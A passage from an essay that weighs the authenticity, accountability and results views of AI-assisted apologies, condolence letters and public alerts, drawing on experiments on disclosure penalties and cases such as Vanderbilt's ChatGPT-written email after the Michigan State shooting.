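Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and rote apologies came last. After the career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biased training data, shifted the blame. For the invented article, no type of apology was preferred by a statistically significant margin. On average, participants rated chatbots' control over their actions, and responsibility for them, at 2.5 out of 7. When they explained their ratings, 39 percent described chatbots as mere programs,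 and 31 percent pointed to the people who build or use them.

Those ratings fit the accountability view, but the choices between apologies hardly test it. Participants never compared a chatbot's apology with a person's, or with a correction that had no apology, and Alice thanked the chatbot whichever version they chose. Among those who chose an explanatory apology, 51 percent said they valued the explanation and only about 8 percent mentioned accountability, though Ashktorab and colleagues call it a key reason for people's preferences. People can want to know why a booking went wrong without thinking that anyone has apologised. Participants who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to prefer the empathic version, so some people apparently like warm words even when they doubt that the chatbot has agency.

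### Meaning it and standing behind it

On both the accountability and authenticity views, it is wrong to paste in an apology unread, but the views differ on a letter that the sender has read. Suppose a manager asks an AI for a condolence letter to a colleague's widow. She reads the draft, deletes a sentence about a fishing trip that never happened, and means the rest. Someone who holds the authenticity view may think she skipped what mattered, which was thinking about her colleague until she found something to say. On the accountability view, she has done nothing wrong, because she can answer for what the letter says. If it mentions his patience with new staff and the widow writes back to ask about that, the manager can tell her.

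Suppose an engineer at the water company posts an apology from its account and promises free bottled water. He wrote every word himself and meant it. The company then deletes the post and announces that he didn't speak for it. The customers have heard one employee's sincere regret, but the company hasn't apologised and nobody will deliver the water. On the accountability view, the engineer was free to apologise for his own part but not in the company's name.

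### Signatures that nobody has earned

A signature doesn't prove that anyone read the text. An official who approves two hundred AI drafts in a shift has the authority to send them and may lose her job over a bad one, but she couldn't explain any of them. If accountability meant only that someone could be punished, a company could hire a person to take the blame, so whoever answers for a message must also be able to explain it.

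Labels don't solve this. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that disclosure can reveal AI involvement but can't determine who understands, endorses and answers for the result. A label may even make a signature more convincing when the signer hasn't taken responsibility for the message. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* found in American and British surveys about crisis messages that trust rose when disclosure was clear, especially when messages highlighted human oversight. Presumably trust would rise just as much if the overseer had only glanced at the draft.

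Defenders of the view therefore have to require more than a name on the message. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that researchers are responsible for a claim in substance only if they can understand, justify and defend it, even if they couldn't have produced it from scratch. The practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the AI's output as sufficient justification. A duty officer who recommends the eastern road passes this test if she can explain that the western bridge floods first, but not if she can only say that the road was in the draft. How much she must check depends on what she delegated. If the AI only tidied her grammar, a quick read may be enough, but if it chose which streets to evacuate, she has to compare them with the flood map.

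The philosopher Levy, whom Mirończuk discusses, objects that in very large scientific collaborations often no one can answer for a whole paper, so it seems unfair to deny AI authorship because it can't. Mirończuk replies that each contributor needs to answer only for the claims in their own part. A flood alert could work the same way, with a hydrologist answering for the forecast and the duty officer for the decision to evacuate. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) adds that the last person to sign shouldn't bear all the consequences when an institution controls review and withdrawal.

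Software can make writers more deliberate about adopting an AI's words. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool that shows the AI's words in grey until the writer accepts them, because writers may otherwise take in text without noticing. A tired official can still press "accept" absently, and experiments would need to test whether reviewers catch errors in practice. A duty officer with four minutes before the river tops its banks can't reconstruct everything, but she can check the road and the shelter against her own map and delete any sentence she couldn't defend to a caller.

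## The case for judging a message by its results

The results view judges a message by whether it leaves the recipient better off. On this view, an AI should write a flood alert if it can reach households two minutes sooner than the duty officer can and tell them, in a language they read, which road is open. The same test applies to apologies and condolences. Battisti says that Jamie owes Kia only the clumsier apology that Jamie can manage alone. Someone who holds the results view would ask how the clumsier apology helps Kia.

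### Writing at the worst time

People usually have to write eulogies and apologies when they are least able to write well. Zahn (2023), in *ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity*, describes Tori McCun, whose father died suddenly and who was too grief-stricken to start his eulogy. She had ChatGPT ask her questions about him, answered with her and her siblings' memories, and revised its draft. Her listeners praised the speech, though her sisters are still uneasy about how she wrote it. Melissa Buckley, who was moving her company's offices when her stepson married, used ChatGPT to plan a video message and put its main points in her own words. She denied that this was a shortcut. If you give ChatGPT specifics, she said, "that means you personally took the time to put the thought into it."

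Elyse Nguyen's wedding vows began as a joke. According to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT Wedding Vows Are A Growing Trend*, she found the first output cheesy but liked its structure, so she added humour and details about her husband and kept much of the rest. All three women supplied the details themselves, so their messages were AI-assisted. Their examples are a good case for using AI to help with drafting, but not for pasting in whatever it produces without such details.

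Experimental evidence also suggests that people who care often fail to show it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort a language model playing someone in trouble, for example after a death in the family. Afterwards, 87 percent said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" understanding, but AI judges rated only 9 percent as doing so effectively. How empathic people considered themselves had almost no relation to how well they did. In a follow-up, people who compared pairs of conversations mostly preferred those the AI judges had scored higher, so the scores are probably meaningful. However, nobody in real distress took part.

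Some participants got feedback from an AI coach between conversations, which raised their scores by about one standard deviation, a large effect. But the coach didn't write their messages, and they hardly ever copied a whole phrase it had recommended. Kumar and colleagues argue that people should learn this skill rather than outsource it. That advice suits people with time to practise better than those who need to write a condolence message within days.

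In an earlier trial, the AI did supply sentences. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, had 300 members of the support platform TalkLife answer real posts from people seeking help. A randomly chosen group could get AI suggestions for sentences to add or replace. Other TalkLife members preferred the replies from this group 47 percent of the time and those from the unaided group 37 percent of the time, with the rest tied. Software also scored each reply's empathy from 0 to 6:

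| Writers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the replies hard to write | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

The AI's help nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of writer. However, the researchers asked about difficulty only after the task, so having the AI may have changed who reported difficulty. They also did not ask the people who wrote the posts how the replies made them feel.

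### A letter or nothing

Without AI, the sender of an AI-assisted letter would often have written nothing, so comparing it with a heartfelt letter they wrote alone can be misleading. In *The stigma associated with bereavement by suicide and other sudden deaths*, a woman whose mother had died recalls a close friend who avoided her at first: "She didn't know what to say, she didn't know what to do." *Support received after bereavement by suicide and other sudden deaths* reports that 20 percent of 3,432 young British adults had received no support after a sudden bereavement.

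Doctors often don't send condolence letters either. For *Letters of condolence*, Hayward, Makinde and Vasudev (2016) surveyed 47 cancer and palliative care consultants in Yorkshire, and only 20 of them often or always wrote to families after a patient's death. Those who never wrote commonly said that they were too busy or that a letter felt too personal. *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* adds that doctors lack guidance on how to write one. A chatbot could save doctors time and give them guidance, but it couldn't resolve the worry about being too personal.

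AI help seems to make some people more willing to write. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, built a writing assistant for online mental health forums and interviewed 15 people who tried it. Eight mostly read such forums without replying, because they were uncomfortable composing a supportive answer. Several of the eight said they would be more willing to reply with the tool's help. One said, "I had more energy to respond to different things."

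Some people disagree that something is better than nothing. Thirty-six of the Yorkshire doctors said they would refuse to send a set letter in which only the dead patient's name changed, and one wrote that it "would be worse than nothing". A forum moderator whom Kim and colleagues interviewed feared that a suicidal person who found out that a reply came from AI would feel worse than if nobody had answered. The doctors and the moderator were guessing how recipients would feel. The doctors were also objecting to identical letters, and some would have accepted a template they could adapt, which is closer to what McCun did.

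Another weakness of the silence argument is that people stay silent partly because they misjudge how a message will be received. Dungan, Munguia Gomez and Epley (2022), in *Too Reluctant to Reach Out*, found that students who sent supportive messages to people they knew underestimated how well the recipients would take them. Epley, Kardas and colleagues, in *Undersociality*, explain that people judge their own gestures by competence, while recipients judge them by warmth. If so, a mourner would welcome the clumsy note that its writer is ashamed to send. Telling people this might get more letters written than offering them a chatbot would, and people would write the letters themselves. It won't help everyone, since some people freeze at a blank page even when they know that any kind word would do.

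The letter itself may also do only limited good. According to an abstract in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2020, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2020), relatives of people who died in intensive care accepted condolence letters well, but no single measure of this kind had been shown to reduce their psychiatric symptoms.

### People who find writing itself hard

If Pavel had to apologise to Ruth in English without a translator, he might spend all evening on three misspelt lines. Ruth couldn't know that, and she might think he had written them quickly. The signalling argument therefore works against him, because readers have to guess at the effort from the finished text. A translated apology would give her better evidence of his regret than the one he wrote alone. Much the same is true of a writer with dyslexia. Alice MacLachlan, a philosopher of apology whom Zahn interviewed,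 acknowledges the risk that an apology won't come from the heart, but she likes the idea that "language has power and that power might be shared more equitably".

Some autistic people describe a similar benefit. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some used it to soften drafts that colleagues might take as aggressive. One wanted to complain to a colleague that three messages in a week had brought only a vague answer while users were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm request that the colleague take the lead. The benefit may be greater for people who can't rely on speech. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites research in which communication devices built on language models greatly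 reduced the physical and mental effort autistic users needed to communicate.

Using AI can also harm these writers. One user in Ma and colleagues' study came to depend on ChatGPT for every email and called this "the ultimate masking", a reference to the exhausting practice of hiding autistic traits to fit in. The recipients presumably got the smooth emails they wanted. Judging the emails only by their effect on recipients would leave out the harm to the sender, who might have been better off with colleagues who tolerated bluntness.

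Most people seem content with AI-written messages at work. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon found that 887 working adults rated such messages as professional and effective. Some of the versions that disclosed the use of AI scored lower on sincerity and caring, but only slightly.

### One recipient or everyone

So far the argument has been about one message and one recipient. In this individual version of the results view, people should use AI if the recipient will be better off for it. The collective version is about what happens to everyone once such messages are common, and it can lead to a very different answer.

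Suppose a hundred colleagues hear of a death, and sixty of them care. Without AI, 48 of those who care write a thoughtful letter, and so do 8 of the forty who don't. With AI, the numbers rise to 54 and 32. The share of letters that come from people who care is then

$$\frac{48}{48+8} \approx 86\% \text{ before, and } \frac{54}{54+32} \approx 63\% \text{ after.}$$

The widow gets thirty more letters, including six from people who cared and would have stayed silent. But she now learns hardly anything from a letter, since she could have guessed without opening one that 60 percent of his colleagues cared. No single sender has done her noticeable harm, but each has slightly reduced what she can learn from all the other letters, including those that people wrote unaided.

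Something like this has happened to job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a large freelancing site that gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent, and employers paid more attention to work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

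The comparison is loose because cover letters are evidence of ability, whereas condolences are evidence of care. Employers could also fall back on work histories. Old friends have a shared history to rely on, but strangers on a forum don't. The people Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that if forum members knew a writing tool was available, everyone would start to doubt even the replies that people had written themselves. Kim and colleagues call this *authorship spillover*. Khadpe and colleagues warn of a race in which people must express more and more warmth to have the effect that plainer words once had.

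Someone who cares only about results can therefore favour restraint in using AI. Each sender who uses it gains a little but makes everyone's words less believable, and most of that harm falls on others. A norm against AI-written condolences could leave mourners better off overall, even if each one would have comforted somebody. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that the damage is avoidable if people can clearly tell which messages had AI help. The damage might also do some good, if senders start to visit because a letter no longer proves much.

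This argument for restraint doesn't apply to flood alerts, because nobody reads them as proof of the duty officer's feelings. Alerts depend on a different shared resource, the public's belief that they are accurate. AI would weaken that belief only if it made more mistakes than people do.

### Comfort that rests on a mistake

Defenders of authenticity can reply to the individual version of this argument. They can say that a message may comfort someone only because she believes something false about how it was written. Suppose the manager asks an AI for a condolence letter, giving it no details, and signs the result. The widow is comforted because she thinks the manager spent an evening remembering her husband.

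The widow's comfort alone can't justify the message, because it would equally excuse a manager who had despised her husband. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He argued that most of us wouldn't plug in, because we want to do things and not merely feel as if we had. If getting what one wanted is part of the result, and the widow wanted the manager's own memories, then she got a worse result than she knows.

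People are usually comforted by the belief that the sender cares, and that belief is often true. When a friend is too upset to write well, AI can help convey care that the friend's own letter would have hidden. Radu notes that people already rely on stock phrases such as "I'm so sorry for your loss", which no mourner takes for original work. But people don't accept every kind of help. In an experiment by Liu, described in ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*, participants thought just as badly of a friend who got help from another person as of one who used AI.

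In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests a useful test, which is to ask whether you would be comfortable telling your partner that AI helped with your vows. If the truth would spoil the message, the message probably depended on a false belief. The manager's letter fails this test, but Nguyen's vows pass because her husband knew AI had helped and agreed to use them.

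### Who pays for the rare error

Defenders of accountability object that a good average doesn't help the person who gets a bad message. One Yorkshire doctor worried about a family that loses two members and receives the same letter twice. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study imagined someone posting an AI reply without reading it, and so telling a person in distress, "I'm really glad to hear that".

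People make such mistakes too, so those who judge messages by results can't assume that unaided writing is safe. Their best answer is to count accountability among the things that improve results. As an invented example, suppose officers make a serious error in 2 of every 100 alerts they write, and correct it within ten minutes because callers reach someone who knows what the alert said. An AI makes only 1 such error, but it goes uncorrected for an hour because nobody is watching. Over a hundred alerts, the officers leave households with wrong instructions for 20 minutes in total and the AI for 60. If the AI drafts the alerts and an informed officer answers the phone, the total falls to 10. A more accurate author can therefore still produce a worse result, which is why the two views may often recommend the same arrangement.

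The accountability view and the results view don't agree completely. A family that followed a wrong alert into floodwater is owed an explanation, and probably compensation, even if the system that misled them makes fewer mistakes than any officer. The accountability view holds that someone has to owe it to them, while on the results view that matters only if it prevents or relieves harm. Sharing a system also changes the risk, because one flaw in an AI used by forty counties could put the same wrong sentence in forty alerts on the same night.

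Much of the remaining disagreement between the three views depends on facts that experiments and incidents can help to settle.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Do recipients lose anything when an AI writes the words? | If AI-written apologies fail or condolences stop comforting, the results view joins the authenticity view in opposing them. |
| Why do people think less of senders who use AI? | If they miss the effort, a sender can show effort in other ways. If they simply find AI strange, the reaction may fade. |
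| Do recipients notice? | If they don't, the individual version has little to fear for now, but more people are comforted by a false belief. |
| Is AI text more accurate? | If it is, the results view favours AI for warnings, and the accountability view still requires someone to answer for them. |
| Does human review catch errors? | If it does, the accountability view can allow AI drafts of almost anything. If it doesn't, a signature on a draft is worth little. |

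## Apologies: whether AI help makes them fail

An apology can fail because the recipient doesn't believe it, or because they believe it and still won't forgive. There is good evidence that people find an apology less sincere once they know AI helped write it. There is less evidence on whether AI help affects forgiveness, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether the sender would have done better without AI.

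### Apologies between colleagues and friends

*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies in which participants read about a conflict between people at work and judged an apology from someone who had chosen to communicate it with AI tools. Across the studies, using these tools made the apology seem less authentic, which made participants less willing to forgive. Admitting to the tools didn't help the person apologising, so concealment can't have been the main objection.

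However, participants thought the apology no less authentic when the person had picked only one of the three tools available. Glikson and Asscher suggest that someone who takes less help seems to stay closer to what they first meant to say. This is encouraging for people who apologise in a second language, since the imagined workplace was multilingual and machine translation was one of the study's subjects. But participants knew that two tools had gone unused, and may have been giving the person credit for restraint. A real recipient seldom knows what help the sender turned down. Ruth would see only an apology in good English and, at most, a note that AI had translated it. The studies also appeared only about three months after ChatGPT was released, so participants can have had little experience of chatbots that write a whole apology from a simple request.

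Later experiments have confirmed that apologies seem less sincere when AI is involved. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes one that Cao and Li published in October 2026, in which 546 people played an instructor reading a student's apology. The clearer the signs of AI were, the less sincere they found the apology. Khadpe and colleagues, whose scenarios include an apology from an imaginary friend called John, found that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of its sender's character. Claessens, Veitch and Everett asked 3,935 British participants in six studies what they thought of people who hand various tasks to AI. Apologies, love letters and wedding vows were among the tasks for which people judged AI users most harshly, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*.

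Those participants thought less of the user even when the user was honest about the AI, had good reasons for using it and finished the message themselves. The result on honesty agrees with Glikson and Asscher, but the result on finishing the message is hard to reconcile with their finding that light use does no harm. Both findings may hold, because the British participants were judging the character of a stranger who hadn't wronged them. A person can think a colleague was a bit lazy to use AI and still accept the apology.

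For the same reason, the studies of character can't replace studies of forgiveness. The evidence that AI makes colleagues or friends less forgiving still comes largely from Glikson and Asscher's scenarios. Participants in a scenario know little besides the apology, so doubts about it understandably make them less willing to forgive. Ruth might find Pavel's paragraph suspiciously smooth and forgive him anyway, because he has never let her down before.

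### Apologies from companies

The experiments have also found a disclosure penalty for company apologies. These might seem safer to delegate, because customers have no friendship with whoever drafts them and know that companies pay people to write them.

Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, showed 464 participants a company's apology for a crisis. They attributed it to a person, an AI or no stated author, and used a tone that stressed either warmth or competence. Participants found the apology more sincere when they thought a person had written it, and felt more negative emotions when they thought an AI had. Lower perceived sincerity and stronger negative emotions were both associated with less trust and less forgiveness. A warm tone reduced these negative effects. The paper cites an earlier experiment, by Lim, Schneider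 and others, that attributed an identical corporate apology for a data breach to an AI or to a person.

Alhammad, Etheridge and Piercy ran a similar experiment with a fictional chocolate maker whose bars had made customers ill after an employee tampered with them. The 447 participants, all journalism and communication students, each read one press release that apologised, sympathised or simply gave information. Its stated author was either an AI system or a spokesperson called Chris Smith (Dolan, 2025, *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*).

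| Average rating | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Credibility of the message | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Reputation of the company | 4.84 | 4.49 |

The gap in the author's credibility is real but small, at 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Apologising made no significant difference to any of these ratings compared with sticking to the facts. Perhaps readers blamed the employee and didn't think the company had much to apologise for.

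In this design, however, replacing Chris Smith with an AI removed both the person who had composed the release and the only named person who could answer for it. In the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*, Piercy says that the public "can't hang responsibility on a machine". That is the concern behind the accountability view, and the company could address it by having the AI draft the release and Smith check and sign it. A penalty for an AI author doesn't show how readers would judge a release produced that way.

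Kirk and Givi (2024), in *The AI-Authorship Effect*, varied the writer and the signer separately. In seven preregistered experiments, people who believed that AI had written a company's emotional message were less loyal to the company and less likely to recommend it. They found the message less authentic and felt moral disgust, roughly a sense that the company had done something dishonest and fake. The effect was weaker when the message was factual, when the AI had only edited it, or when the AI signed under its own name. In an example from Newswise, people viewed a memo signed "The Summit Apparel AI Chatbot" more favourably than AI-written messages with a company representative's signature.

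Adding a human signature to an AI-written apology may make matters worse. Someone has to sign the apology to be accountable for it, but readers who learn that the signer didn't write it may feel cheated. The signer can take responsibility without misleading readers by stating only what is true, for example that the director has read the statement and will stand by it. Kirk and Givi's results don't show whether that wording would help.

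The effect reversed when people believed the sender was reusing a message that someone else had written, and they preferred the AI's version. Companies often reuse apologies, so an airline that sends the same three sentences after every delay might lose nothing by admitting that an AI wrote a fresh one, although customers would have to know that the alternative was a template.

These findings may not extend to apologies. Science Says' *When AI-written messages backfire* describes several of the messages, including encouragement for a customer on a diet plan and sympathy after a founder's death, but no apology. An apology usually comes with a remedy, and a customer who has just received a refund may not care who wrote the note. The percentages also sound more alarming than they are. Science Says reports 141 percent more disgust when AI wrote a message that a person signed than when a person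 wrote and signed it. Most people feel very little disgust at a marketing email, so a small rise can be a large percentage. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a rise from 1.2 to 2.9 is about 140 percent and still leaves the average reader below the middle.

### Compared with what the company would have sent

A company that adopts AI also gets different words, and the new ones may be better.

*When customers know it's AI* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers collected 18 complaints from food-delivery platforms in China and Britain, along with the merchants' replies, and had an AI write a second reply to each complaint. Then 180 participants, mostly young, each read three complaints, with one of the two replies to each. They guessed whether a merchant or an AI had written each reply, rated it, learned the true author and rated it again.

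Before participants learned who had written the apologies, 66 percent were satisfied with the AI's and 55 percent with the human ones. Many of the human replies were poor. One merchant defended the price of a disappointing pork knuckle and didn't apologise. When a customer had vomited after a meal, another merchant brushed them off by mentioning a hotline, while the AI offered an apology, an investigation, a refund and compensation for medical costs.

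Learning who wrote the apologies changed the ratings less than one would expect from the other experiments. Ratings of the AI's apologies didn't change significantly, but ratings of the human ones did, and Hao and colleagues report that they rose. The p-value for that change, which is the chance of seeing one at least as large if the disclosure had no effect, was 0.002. Running sixteen such tests makes a fluke more likely, but this result passes even a strict correction for that, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. Readers may have been giving human writers extra credit more than marking the AI down. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that in emotional cases people react badly to an AI's simulated empathy once they know about it. The tests on apologies give that conclusion little support, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest drop.

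The AI's early lead doesn't show that it wrote better. The researchers had told it to cover redress as well as apology, and it could make generous offers because it didn't have to pay for them. Satisfaction with redress was 70 percent for the AI and 58 percent for the merchants. A restaurant that sent such a reply unread would have to honour the offer of medical compensation or go back on it, and either might hurt it more than a clumsy apology. A fair test of the writing would have the AI and the merchants offer the same refund.

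### Students, defendants and a dead man's forgiveness

AI-written apologies that drew public objections usually had other faults too. The Illinois professors were pleased with the first apology they received for cheating. Vigdor and Ziegler (2025), reporting for the *New York Times*, quote Karle Flanagan's reaction: "Thank you. They're owning up to it." Then a second and a third email arrived, with everybody sincerely apologising, "and suddenly it became a little less sincere". She would presumably have felt much the same if the students had all copied a paragraph from the same etiquette book, so her objection was mainly to the sameness. The students had also written only after their professors accused them, which makes any apology look a bit self-serving.

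It isn't certain how many of the emails came from a chatbot. A columnist in the student newspaper The Daily Illini (2025) pointed out that the professors had offered no proof, and that the emails they displayed had different greetings and wording apart from the phrase "sincerely apologize". The columnist, who had taken the same course, blamed classes that teach students to write in a stiff professional style. The column argues that even if half of the students used AI, the other half may have meant what they wrote and used the only formal language they had learned. Those students would have lost the benefit of an apology they had written themselves.

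The New Zealand judge questioned the letters as evidence of remorse, though he wasn't entirely consistent. The defendant had burned down the house she rented and assaulted people who came to help her. According to the Otago Daily Times article *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*, she admitted that AI had helped with her letters, and her lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words. The judge partly agreed, calling AI "actually a good tool", but said that drafting an apology with it "undermines the sentiments". The prosecutor accepted that the defendant might still be remorseful, but pointed to her lack of effort.

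The judge's bare request produced letters much like hers, apart from what ABA Journal quotes him as calling "tweaks around the edges". Anyone, remorseful or not, could have obtained such a letter, or a form letter from a solicitor's files. A letter about the police officer she bit, who spent two months on light duties, would have been harder to reproduce with that request, no matter who polished the sentences.

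The sentence also doesn't show how much difference the AI made. The judge started at 45 months and took off 40 percent, including 5 percent for remorse, which left 27 months. Her lawyer wanted a further 5 percent, which would have removed another two and a quarter months. But she had offered to pay reparation and then saved nothing towards it in the months after pleading guilty, so she might not have received the full discount even with a handwritten letter.

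The Irish Examiner's *Go back to ChatGPT to get a better reference than that* (2026) reports a blunter remark that Judge Andrew Cody made at Portlaoise District Court in October, about a reference rather than an apology. Taken literally, he was complaining about the reference's quality, since he told the man to go back to ChatGPT for a better one, but he was probably being sarcastic.

An Arizona judge was moved by words he knew were artificial. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes how the family of a man shot at a traffic light played the court an AI recreation of him, which forgave his killer in words his sister had imagined for him. The judge praised the video, called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart. He then sentenced the killer to ten and a half years.

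On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence. It accepted the genuine recordings in the video but objected that the synthetic part presented the sister's words as the victim's own. Telling the court that the video was artificial didn't fix this. The victim had never said those things, and nobody else has the standing to forgive on his behalf. The sister could have offered her own forgiveness, and AI help with the wording would then probably not have mattered much. The sentencing judge gave the words too much weight even though he knew a machine had produced them, which counts against the idea that people always discount emotional language when they know this.

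Company cases are harder to judge because the public is unlikely to learn whether AI drafted a statement, as the University of Kansas notes. People therefore go by style. Science Says reports that after an outage disrupted several North American universities, Reddit users complained that the apology from the education-technology firm responsible sounded AI-written. Nobody seems to have established that it was. The suspicion hurt the firm anyway, though a bland statement written by its own press office might have been received the same way.

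### What an experiment with real wrongs would look like

Participants in these experiments only imagined being wronged, so the results can't show whether Ruth, who really did wait two hours outside a hospital, would care more or less than they do about how Pavel wrote his apology. She may care less, because she would lose a neighbour by refusing to forgive him, while participants lose nothing, and because she can wait to see whether he turns up next week. Or she may care more, because she was the one he forgot.

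They also leave out the people who would otherwise have said nothing. Suppose a hundred people each owe somebody an apology. Without AI, sixty of them apologise, and half of those are forgiven, as are 10 percent of the forty who stay silent. With AI, eighty apologise, but the recipients know about the AI and forgive only 45 percent of them. The numbers forgiven are then

$$60 \times 0.5 + 40 \times 0.1 = 34 \text{ without AI, and } 80 \times 0.45 + 20 \times 0.1 = 38 \text{ with it.}$$

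To take invented figures, AI help might raise the number of apologies from 60 to 80 but cut the share forgiven from 50 to 45 percent. Each apology would be less effective, but the number of people reconciled would rise from 30 to 36. AI would do net harm only if fewer than 37.5 percent of apologies were forgiven. An experiment that shows everyone an apology can measure the fall in forgiveness but not the rise in the number of apologies.

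A field study could measure both. A mediation service might recruit people who admit they wronged someone, and offer a randomly chosen half an AI writing tool before they have decided whether to apologise. The researchers would have to count everyone, including those who never send anything. They would keep the messages so independent readers could judge whether the AI had improved them. They would also truthfully tell a randomly chosen group of recipients how the sender wrote the apology. A month later, they would ask the recipients whether they had forgiven the sender, and check whether the two were still in touch.

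Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. For a small effect of 0.2 that is 400, and four groups (with and without the tool, told and not told) would take 1,600 pairs of people. Few mediation services could find that many. A food-delivery platform could do it much more easily, by varying the apology at random while keeping the refund the same and then watching who orders again. The corporate question will probably be settled first, although apologies between friends are the ones people worry about more.

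## Condolences: whether comfort depends on who wrote it

A condolence can hurt people, though it can't fail in quite the way an apology does, because a mourner has nothing to forgive. The best-known case involving AI is the email a Vanderbilt University office sent in February 2023.

### The Vanderbilt email

On 13 February 2023 a gunman killed three students and injured five at Michigan State University. Three days later the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed the college about the killings. The email urged readers to "come together as a community" and ended with a credit in small print that read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". Academic writers use "personal communication" to cite private letters and conversations.

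Reports differ on who signed the message. HuffPost mentions two administrators. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) names associate dean Nicole Joseph, assistant dean Hasina Mohyuddin and graduate student Chenxi Zhu. The student newspaper also names all three, so HuffPost seems to have counted only the deans.

The Peabody email was vague. *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (Perrotta, 2023), the student newspaper's first report, noted that the email mentioned Peabody once and otherwise contained nothing specific to Vanderbilt. The email also referred to "recent Michigan shootings", although there had been only one incident. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* adds, citing the *Washington Post*, that the email listed nobody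 students could contact for support. The dean of students had already written to students on 14 February, so the purpose of the second email is unclear.

Joseph apologised the next evening. She called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment" and said it contradicted the college's values at a time of sorrow, though she still believed in the email's message of inclusivity. On 18 February Camilla Benbow, the college's dean, announced that Joseph and Mohyuddin would step back while her office looked into what had happened. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023), she said the email had bypassed the usual review and senior administrators hadn't known about it. Joseph and Mohyuddin returned on 11 April. The Vanderbilt Hustler quotes Benbow as confident that the college had "addressed the issues", but she didn't say what they were.

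Several students objected to the use of AI itself. Laith Kayat, whose sister attended Michigan State, called it "disgusting". Joseph Sexton thought it wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". Samuel Lu found it hard to take a message seriously when its senders hadn't taken the time to put their own feelings into words. His objection would also apply to a paragraph copied from last year's condolence email.

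Other complaints had little to do with AI. Jackson Davis said that universities everywhere put out "milquetoast, mealymouthed statements that really say nothing", and that this email only made the habit obvious. An editor could have corrected the plural and added a counsellor's phone number without knowing who wrote the draft. The plural was a wording error, although the Prindle Institute essayist found nothing badly worded in the email.

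It is unclear how much of the text came from ChatGPT. According to an ABC News report, carried on the apicciano blog at the City University of New York, Joseph didn't answer when asked how much of it a person had paraphrased. If the signers reworked the draft, they may have introduced the mistaken plural. The students the newspaper quoted all knew that the email credited ChatGPT, so their anger can't show how they would have reacted to the same email without the credit.

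### A friend's card in someone else's words

Experiments can separate the effect of who is credited with a message from the effect of its wording. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) asked 208 people to imagine a close friend who offered them support, gave them advice or marked their birthday. The friend did this alone, with help from AI or with help from another person. Compared with participants whose friend had acted alone, those whose friend had used AI thought the friend had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of the friend's commitment to it.

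Help from another person didn't differ significantly from AI help in how much effort participants saw, how satisfied or uncertain they felt, or how appropriate they found it. This counts against the idea that people object only to machines. But with only about 70 participants for each kind of help, the study would probably have missed a small difference.

None of those tasks involved a death. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) came closer in *The illusion of empathy*, in which 120 people read about Anna, a woman in hospital. Half read that she had just had her first baby, and the rest read that she was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a printed note offering "a warm thought during this time". Participants rated the note from 1 to 5, learned whether Roberta, ChatGPT or the florist had written it, and then rated it again.

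| Who composed the note | Authenticity, before and after | Respect, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83, then 4.35 | 4.42, then 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78, then 2.08 | 4.42, then 3.40 |
| The florist | 3.80, then 2.15 | 4.35, then 3.60 |

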